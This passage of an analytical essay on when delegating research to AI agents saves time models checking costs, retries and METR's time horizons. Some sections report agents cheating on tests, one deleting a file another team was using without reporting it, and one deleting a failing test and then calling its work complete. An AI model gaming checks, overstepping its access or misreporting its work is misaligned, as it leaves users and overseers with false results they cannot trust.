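Other people also do some of the reviewing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer had both grown several times faster than their output. The data come from a vendor, not an experiment, so other changes at these companies may explain part of the pattern. Still, developers who count only their own hours will overestimate the speedup if colleagues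 do the checking.

### How hard should a worker check?

So far *c* has been a fixed number, but in Huang and colleagues' model, workers choose how much effort to put into checking. Workers catch more of the AI's errors when they put in more effort, with diminishing returns, and those more skilled at checking catch more with the same effort. When workers catch an error, they redo the task by hand.

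In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gains 8 points for a correct result and loses 6 for a wrong one. Suppose doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1 point. The worker gets it right 75 percent of the time, so working by hand is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 points on average. The AI is right 65 percent of the time and costs nothing to run, so delegating without checking is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 points.

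A worker who is bad at checking should do this task by hand, because checking would take more effort than the errors caught are worth. The value of delegating and then checking rises with checking skill, and at some level of skill it also reaches 3.5 points. At that level, a worker who delegates does best by spending 0.75 points of effort on checking, which catches about 35 percent of the AI's errors. A slight improvement in skill from just below that level to just above it changes the best choice from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

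The results differ much less than the behaviour does. The worker who delegates gets 74.1 percent of tasks right, compared with 75 percent by hand, and puts in about an eighth less effort. The worker is equally well off either way, but delegation leaves the employer slightly worse off because, in this example, the employer cares more than the worker does about errors and less about the worker's effort.

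Some changes are gradual. If the task took 3 points of effort by hand instead of 1, the worker would delegate it whatever their checking skill. They would not check at all if their skill were very low. Above a certain level, they would check a little, then gradually more as their skill increased.

The jump comes from assuming that each extra task delegated is worth the same as the last. A real researcher's tasks vary, and they might switch to delegating easy tasks long before hard ones, which would make the overall change look smoother. Huang and colleagues report that the same general pattern holds when they add tasks of different difficulty and workers who misjudge the AI. They also find that a better AI can make some workers' results less valuable to their employer, because it leads those workers to delegate more than the employer would want.

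### Failures that are hard to see

In GDPval, experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing work, or less than 2 percent of all its work, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues do not count the damage from such mistakes in their speedups. Trying GPT-5 once saves about 43 minutes per task. If a user accepted all of the catastrophic results by mistake, and each took about 40 hours to fix, the savings would disappear.

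Errors can accumulate over a long series of edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music. They gave each model pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files back in date order. Perfect work would restore the original document, so a program could measure the damage without an answer key. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted a quarter of the content on average.

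About 80 percent of the damage came from a few large errors. The models left documents almost intact in some rounds, then lost 10 to 30 percentage points or more in a single round. GPT-5.4 made an error that large within the first two edits in 14 percent of runs, and within 20 edits in 55 percent. A user who checked the first two edits carefully would therefore usually find nothing seriously wrong, and might stop checking before the damage happened. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly changed it, which is presumably harder to notice.

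This problem affects machine learning researchers less than most, because they work largely in Python. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python files without loss. But a research project also contains notes, tables of results and draft papers, and the models did not do nearly as well in any other field. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with basic tools for editing files and running code did 6 points worse on average than they did without them.

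After the paper attracted attention, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and say it doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. Commercial products can also reduce the damage by checking each step automatically. The models have improved quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o kept 15 percent of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 72 percent. Newer models probably do better still.

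Cheating can also be hard to see in the finished work. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results for 20 models, each tested on 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent. It also describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it, and a check of free space alone would not have revealed the problem.

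If an agent almost never cheats, a passed test is good evidence that the work is done, and *c* can be small. If it cheats in half of its runs, a person also has to read the work. The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, though, and an agent may cheat much more or less often on a given research project.

The wording of the task can also affect whether agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. In the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work, 33 percent cheated. Keeping some tests hidden, as METR did in 2025, should make cheating harder, but someone has to write those tests.

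Asking an agent how its work went is not a reliable substitute for checking it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then reported the conversion as complete. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models in its cybersecurity tests cheated. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models' answers described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute used another language model to find cases of cheating, and that model may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

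### How carefully people check

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined the results of 20 studies of automatic aids, such as alarms that warn of a fault. When an aid was right less than about 70 percent of the time, people did worse with it than without it.

The 70 percent figure is much higher than the 30 percent break-even rate in the ten-task example, but Wickens and Dixon looked at how well people performed, not how many hours they saved. The people in such studies are often busy with another task and can't investigate every alarm, so a wrong alarm can lead directly to a wrong action. A researcher who checks every result properly can throw out the bad ones and lose only time. The 70 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to when delegation saves time, but a useful warning for a researcher who is too busy to check. Huang and colleagues cite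 evidence that people check AI output less thoroughly when they are under time pressure or have a lot to think about, and studies in which people relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them.

People seem to check a machine less closely when it behaves predictably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers were much worse at noticing the faults it missed than when its reliability kept changing.

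Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a particular kind of object in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 percent of these objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did.

Reviewing code is not much like searching a picture, but the figures give a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 results from an agent that fails half the time and misses 7 percent of the failures, leaving 35 undetected errors. If the agent instead fails 1 percent of the time and the researcher misses 30 percent of the 10 failures, 3 go undetected. The failure rate is 50 times lower, but the number of undetected errors falls only about twelvefold. To keep missing only 7 percent,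 the researcher would probably have to spend longer on each check, when checking already takes up most of the human time still needed.

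## For which research tasks is a 50 percent success rate enough?

A 50 percent success rate can be enough when the agent can retry a task and a program can check its attempts. Failures then take almost no human time, so even an agent that fails nine times in ten can save a lot of work. The same success rate is less useful if a person has to redo every failure by hand. The rate a task needs depends on how people find out about failures and how much time and compute another attempt takes, which is a strong reason not to set one reliability threshold for all research.

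### Letting the agent try again

Suppose the researcher in the ten-task example stops redoing failures and sends them back to the agent with the same instructions. As in the GDPval estimates, each success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The researcher describes each task once but has to check every attempt, so:

expected human time = *s* + *c*/*p*

If the agent retries its failures, the ten tasks take 20 attempts on average at a 50 percent success rate. Describing the tasks takes 4 hours and checking the attempts takes 40, for a total of 44 hours. The total is 64 hours when the researcher redoes the failures, so retrying raises the speedup from 1.25 to 1.8.

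| Success rate | Attempts per success | Speedup if a person redoes failures | Speedup if the agent retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Letting agents retry failed tasks narrows the gap in speedup between weaker and stronger agents. Raising the success rate from 50 to 90 percent doubles the speedup if a person redoes the failed tasks, but increases it by only about two-thirds if the agent retries them. At a 10 percent success rate, retrying loses time, because the researcher would spend 20 hours checking ten attempts at a task that takes eight hours by hand.

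If an automatic test replaces the researcher's check, *c* falls to almost zero. The human time is then *s*, and the speedup is 20 whatever the success rate. The success rate affects only the computing cost, which is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. Suppose a researcher's time costs $100 an hour and one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $20. Doing the task by hand costs $800. Describing it to the agent costs $40, which leaves $760, enough for 38 attempts. The agent is therefore cheaper than the researcher if it succeeds more than about 2.6 percent of the time.

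The test has to be accurate as well as easy to run. Suppose it wrongly passes 2 percent of failed attempts, and the researcher accepts the first attempt that passes. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 2 percent of accepted results are wrong. That share rises to 15 percent if the agent succeeds 10 percent of the time, and to two-thirds if it succeeds 1 percent of the time, because it then produces 99 failures for every success and about two of those failures pass. Agents that cheat make this worse because their failures are the most likely to pass.

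### Failures that repeat

The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With a 50 percent success rate, seven attempts give a more than 99 percent chance of at least one good result. With a 10 percent success rate, passing 99 percent takes 44 attempts.

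The multiplication works only if the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure on the first doesn't change the chance of success on the second. Attempts by AI agents usually aren't independent. The same model reads the same instructions each time, so if it misunderstands them or lacks some necessary knowledge, it will probably fail again for the same reason.

In METR's data, an agent running GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries can help only with the mixed third. If the agent has an even chance on each attempt at those tasks, retries can raise its overall success rate from 50 percent to at most 67 percent.

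| Attempts allowed | Success if attempts are independent | Success with METR's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

After one failure, the next attempt has only a one in six chance of succeeding, because most of the tasks that failed are ones the agent can't do. After two failures, the chance is one in ten. Both chances are below *c*, which is a quarter in the worked example, so retrying loses time. The researcher should do the task by hand after the first failure, and the speedup goes back to 1.25. Allowing a second attempt would lower it to about 1.2.

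Retrying is more worthwhile when checks are quicker. If a check takes 5 percent of the task time (*c* = 0.05), up to four attempts are worthwhile, and they raise the speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Knowing which tasks are hopeless would help more. If checks took the usual quarter of the task time but the researcher could spot the hopeless third of tasks in advance, doing those by hand and letting the agent retry the others would give a speedup of 1.6.

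The 67 percent ceiling may be too low, because an agent with a 10 percent chance of success on a task would fail all six of METR's runs more than half the time. Given 50 attempts, the agent might solve some of the tasks it "always" failed, but this is useful only if a program checks the results instead of a person. Switching models or adding a hint between attempts may also help, though writing the hint takes human time.

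### Tasks longer than the agent's horizon

The number of tries an agent needs rises quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose, as a simplification, that the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. It would then succeed half the time on a task as long as its 50% horizon, but only one time in eight on a task three times as long.

| Task length | Success rate | Attempts per success | Computing per success | Human checking per success |
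|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × the 50% horizon | 50% | 2 | 2 units | 0.5 × the time by hand |
| 3 × the 50% horizon | 12.5% | 8 | 24 units | 2 × the time by hand |
| 5 × the 50% horizon | 3.1% | 32 | 160 units | 8 × the time by hand |

One attempt at a task as long as the horizon uses one unit of computing, and the table assumes that longer attempts use proportionally more. A task five times that long needs 80 times as much computing for each success. As before, checking takes a quarter of the time the task takes by hand.

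With these figures, a researcher who checks every attempt loses time on any task longer than about 1.9 times the horizon. With an automatic check and the prices used earlier, the agent stays cheaper than a person up to about 5.2 times the horizon. Halving the price of computing would allow twice as many attempts but extend that limit by only one horizon length, while doubling the horizon would double the limit. For long tasks, a more reliable agent is therefore worth much more than a cheaper one. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so they are too optimistic for any task the agent can't do at all.

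Splitting up the work can avoid much of this computing. If a researcher divides a task five horizons long into five equal pieces and can check each piece before the next one starts, each piece takes two attempts on average. The whole task then takes ten short attempts, or 10 units of computing instead of 160. Splitting works best on projects that are collections of shorter tasks, but METR designs its tasks as units that people can't easily split. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

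### Work where failures are cheap

Lewis (2026) writes in *General capability* that progress on an autopilot may be "a long march through the nines", from 99 percent reliability to 99.9 percent and beyond, because anything less is useless. For scientific breakthroughs, it may be that "any% success is transformative". Machine learning research includes both kinds of work.

An agent can fail often at making code faster, for example, and still be useful. The researcher can time each new version, test that it still gives the right output, and keep the old version if the new one is no better. Small gains also add up. Suppose an agent makes 40 attempts to speed up a script, 20 percent of them succeed, and each success cuts the remaining running time by 5 percent. Together, the eight successes would cut the running time by about a third.

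Measured speed varies a little from run to run, so when an agent tries many changes, the one that looks fastest may only have been lucky. If the variation is typically about 2 percent, the best of 100 useless changes will look about 5 percent faster. Timing that change several more times takes little effort and shows whether the speedup is real. Luck also inflates the best test score when an agent tries many training settings, and the remedy there is a second set of test data that the agent hasn't used.

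METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists optimisation among the kinds of work where progress is easy to verify, along with rewriting existing software and finding security holes. METR found that agents at AI companies complete software projects in these areas that would take human experts days or weeks, but do much worse on problems that need strategic judgement.

A better agent still saves time on work like this. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave people eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. This pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI, and it doesn't separate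 the benefit of fewer failures from the benefit of better ideas.

Even lower success rates can be enough in mathematics. If an agent writes its proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a program can check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes these as 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, nearly all from a single agent and a single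 prompt. If each result corresponds to one problem, the success rate was about 9 percent, and lower for complete solutions because some results are partial.

In the ten-task example, a 9 percent success rate is far below break-even. But when the model fails on an open problem, nobody has to solve it by hand, so the failure adds only the human time spent describing the problem and finding out that the attempt failed. Nobody knows how long a person would have needed, so the usual speedup is hard to calculate, and human time per result is a more useful measure. Spending ten minutes preparing each of the 4,000 problems would take about 670 hours, or 1.8 hours per result, before any checking.

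The computing used per result also depends on how many attempts failed. OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If that estimate covers only the successful attempts, and each failed attempt used as much computing, the true figure is about 32 hours per result. This correction could not be made for an earlier OpenAI release of ten results in August. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each solved problem, but not how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

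Manuscripts without a formal proof still take people a lot of time to check. OpenAI warned that some of these may contain errors. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Seventeen out of 722 is a small share, but someone had to find the mistakes. A mathematician who wants to rely on an unformalised result has to read it carefully, and a 9 percent success rate would be much less attractive if people had to read the failures just as carefully.

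### Work where failures are expensive

Large training runs require a much more reliable agent, because retrying them is expensive. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips for 30 days at $2 per chip per hour. The run costs $14.4 million, and so does each retry. Suppose also that delegating the setup to an agent saves a researcher a week, worth $4,000 at the rate used earlier. If a mistake would ruin the whole run, delegation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a mistake by less than about 1 in 3,600.

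An agent can be much less reliable if its mistakes show up early. A mistake noticed after a day wastes $480,000, so the agent can add a failure risk of up to 1 in 120. If the run crashes within the first hour, the loss is $20,000, and even an added risk of 1 in 5 is acceptable. This is one reason to rehearse on a small run first. The danger comes from mistakes that a rehearsal doesn't reveal, such as a fault in data that the model reaches only in the third week.

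People can also delegate watching for such problems. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of training-run checks. An agent with that success rate could still be useful alongside a person who investigates its alarms, but it would be a poor replacement for that person if its failures included missed faults.

When evaluation results guide decisions, a wrong result can look exactly like a right one. An evaluation measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and a company may use the results to decide whether to release the model. Suppose an agent tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but a tool the model needs is broken. The model gets a low score, and the company concludes that it is safe. The error is hard to notice because nothing crashes and there is no known correct score to compare with.

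When an agent succeeds half the time, retries help only if someone can tell which attempt was right. Suppose a researcher asks an agent three times which of two training methods works better and takes the majority answer. If each answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, so does the majority. With a reliable check that could pick out a correct attempt, the chance of success would be 87.5 percent. Voting does help stronger agents, raising an 80 percent success rate to about 90 percent and a 90 percent rate to about 97 percent. Like the 87.5 percent figure, these gains require independent errors, and three agents that use the same broken tool will agree on the same wrong answer.

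### Judgement without a clear test

Success is hard to define for some research tasks, such as choosing a research direction or deciding what an evaluation should measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report that METR published in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes results on tasks of this kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored.

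METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The same article reports that METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That sounds harsher than the rating, but both can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

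These results don't give researchers a success rate to put into the formulas. METR has only a few such tasks, and most of the human completion times in its new collection are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, told MIT Technology Review that tasks like these are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

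A low success rate can be enough for some judgement tasks, if an expert can recognise a good answer quickly. Suppose one in 20 of an agent's research ideas is worth pursuing. If a researcher can dismiss a bad idea in two minutes, finding a good one takes 40 minutes on average, which may be time well spent. But if each idea has to be tested with a week-long experiment, finding a good one takes 20 weeks on average. Evaluation designs probably fall in between, since an expert can reject many of them on reading but may need to build the promising ones to find out whether they work.

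Progress may also be slower on tasks that are hard to check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that showed faster progress were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. AI companies can use such checks in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without easy checks. If so, success rates are rising fastest on the tasks where a researcher could already get by with 50 percent. An agent's average score could then improve a lot without making it much safer to delegate an evaluation or a choice of research direction.

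## Should delegation be judged by the 50 percent or the 80 percent horizon?

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so its average over a whole benchmark is a poor predictor of success on any particular task. METR therefore reports time horizons at two success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A researcher could start from either number when deciding what to delegate.

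The 80% horizon is closer to the reliability that makes delegation clearly worthwhile. But it is harder to estimate, and a researcher who delegated only tasks within it would give up most of the time that Opus 4.6 could save. The predicted success rate for a task of a given length is a better guide than either horizon, and it depends less on the details of METR's method.

### How METR calculates a horizon

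METR first finds out how long each task takes a person by paying contractors, who have an average of about five years' relevant experience, to complete it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product), so that one very slow attempt matters less than it would in an ordinary average. If a task has no reliable times, an expert usually estimates one.

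Time Horizon 1.1, METR's expanded suite of 228 tasks from January 2026, covers work that takes people from a second to more than 20 hours. It consists of 157 tasks from HCAST, which mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, 66 very short software tasks from SWAA, and five tasks from RE-Bench. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite, and the new estimates generally fell within the margins of error of the old ones.

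An agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the success rate, *p*, from the task's length in human time, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that 20 variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

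The number *h* is the 50 percent horizon, because when *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The curve predicts (*h*/*t*)^*β* successes for every failure, so if *β* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the number of successes per failure. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour would then have one success per failure on one-hour tasks, two on half-hour tasks (a 67 percent success rate) and four on 15-minute tasks (80 percent). If *β* were smaller, an agent with the same horizon would do better on tasks longer than an hour and worse on shorter ones.

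Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

When *p* is 80 percent, 1/*p* − 1 is one quarter, so the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if *β* is 1 and a tenth if *β* is 0.6.

### How far apart the horizons are

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope (*β*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 1.0 |
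| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | About 40 hours | 4 to 10 hours (calculated) | 4 to 10 (assumed) | 0.6 to 1.0 (assumed) |

The slopes for the first four models follow from the ratios. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are from Kwa and colleagues' original estimates, and the o3 and GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

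The GPT-6 Astra figures are much rougher. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with a suite that, according to Newsroom America, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is its 50% horizon and a working week is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 4 hours with Opus 4.6's slope and about 10 hours with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

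*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a much higher figure, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. The figure comes from a reconstruction that uses scores on other benchmarks to estimate where the best models would fall on METR's scale. Even with the steepest slope in the table, it would imply a 50% horizon of about 105 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks. METR's own update suggests about one week, so the reconstruction's estimate is probably too high.

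Horizons have grown faster over time. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. Faisal reports that the doubling time in the November update is 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten each year.

In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon in the table grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, although METR describes the two trends as very similar. Either agents improved much more on long tasks than in reliability on shorter ones, or METR's curve exaggerates the difference. At least part of the difference seems to come from the curve.

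Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was slightly longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon had been a year earlier. Someone who insists on 80 percent success would therefore expect agents to reach a given task length only about a year later than someone who accepts 50 percent, despite the tenfold ratio between the two horizons.

### The case for 50 percent

The 50% horizon is easier to estimate because test results are most informative about an agent's limit on tasks it is about as likely to pass as fail. If an agent almost always passes tasks of a certain length, another pass adds little information.

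Faulty tasks also distort the 50 percent horizon less than the 80 percent horizon. Suppose 5 percent of tasks at every length are impossible to pass because they are broken. An agent then has to pass 84.2 percent of the working tasks to score 80 percent overall, and 52.6 percent of them to score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, this makes its 80 percent horizon look 25 percent shorter than it should be, and its 50 percent horizon 10 percent shorter.

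These are good reasons for METR to put the 50% horizon first when it compares models or tracks progress, but they don't make 50% a sensible target for a user. In the worked example, where describing and checking a task together take 30% as long as doing it by hand, delegating a task at the 50% horizon gives a speedup of only 1.25.

### The case for 80 percent

The usual objection to the 50% horizon, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* also raises, is that many real tasks require greater reliability. The redo-by-hand formula shows how much greater. Rearranged, it gives the success rate a researcher needs for a speedup of *S*:

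*p* = 1 + *s* + *c* − 1/*S*

Under the assumptions in the worked example, a speedup of 1.5 requires a success rate of 63 percent, a speedup of 2 requires 80 percent, and a speedup of 3 requires 97 percent. The 80 percent horizon is therefore the longest task on which this researcher can expect to double their speed.

Which horizon to use depends on how long checking takes. If checking took 5 percent of the task time instead of 25 percent, a success rate of 60 percent would be enough to double the researcher's speed. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 6 hours at 60 percent and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 percent. Quicker checks would therefore let the researcher get the same speedup from the same agent on tasks five times as long.

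The 80% horizon is also a poor cut-off for deciding what to delegate. Suppose a researcher has five tasks that would take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 hours by hand, or 27 hours in all, and METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives the right success rates for them. Delegating only the tasks within the 80% horizon means delegating just the one-hour task, which saves about half an hour. Delegating everything within the 50% horizon includes all five tasks and saves more than seven hours, a speedup of 1.37. The agent fails the 12-hour task half the time, but delegating it still saves 2.4 hours on average.

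A stricter cut-off makes sense when checking is slow. If checks took half as long as the tasks, delegating the 12-hour task would lose time and delegating the 8-hour task would barely break even. A stricter cut-off also makes sense when failures are hard to spot, because the calculation assumes that the researcher catches all of them.

An 80% horizon might still help someone choose between agents. According to tdo, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon before GPT-5, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. A researcher with many short tasks might therefore have preferred o3. That would have been a mistake if the difference in how steeply the agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer was only noise, and some evidence suggests such differences often are.

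### Why the 80% horizon is fragile

METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, defined by *h* and *β*, so an agent's results on very long or very short tasks can change its 80% horizon even if its results on tasks near that length stay the same. Kwa pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that an agent that improves on tasks at its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks even though the agent did no worse on them. Kwa described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

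Failures on very easy tasks also have a large effect. For each result, the fitting method penalises the curve by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to that result. A failure with an assigned probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore adds ten times the penalty of a failure with an assigned probability of 1 in 2. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and a few such failures can flatten the whole curve.

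In March 2026, METR tested how much this matters by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to turn failures into passes.

Other reasonable changes to the calculation also move both numbers:

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
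|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | About 9 hours | Over 2 hours | About 4 |
| Standard curve, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 6 |
| Same slope for every model, with that adjustment | 7 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 5 |
| Private tasks only, with that adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute | 5 |

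METR's adjustment corrects for errors in the human times. METR found that 80 percent of individual contractors' times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates were within a factor of four. If METR lists a four-hour task as a one-hour task, an agent that fails it will seem unreliable on one-hour tasks, which lowers its 80 percent horizon. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50 percent horizon of the strongest models. METR considers its adjustment very uncertain, but both errors widen the gap between the horizons.

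On private tasks alone, those whose instructions and solutions METR has not published, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, before any adjustment for errors in task lengths. That is 40 percent lower than when the 34 public tasks are included. Most models' horizons change much less. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent on three tasks that its predecessor had passed half the time or less. These scores are probably genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation. But a handful of tasks accounts for much of the increase from the previous model's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

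METR also tested different curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The predictions were best when every model had the same slope, which is a serious problem for treating the 80% horizon as a separate measure. If all models have the same slope, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by a fixed number, about 5.2 in METR's calculation. Both horizons would then rank models in the same order, and Grok 4 could not lead at one success rate and trail at the other. Agents may differ in slope, but METR's data seem too noisy to measure the differences usefully.

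The uncertainty has less effect on the time a user saves. The next table compares METR's standard curve for Opus 4.6 with the steeper curve that results from passing all the short tasks (a 9-hour 50% horizon and a slope of about 0.95). It uses the same costs as the worked example.

| Task length by hand | Success, standard curve | Speedup | Success, steeper curve | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
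| 15 minutes | 91% | 2.6 | 97% | 3.0 |
| 1 hour | 81% | 2.1 | 89% | 2.4 |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1.6 | 68% | 1.6 |
| 8 hours | 56% | 1.35 | 53% | 1.3 |
| 24 hours | 40% | 1.1 | 28% | 1.0 |

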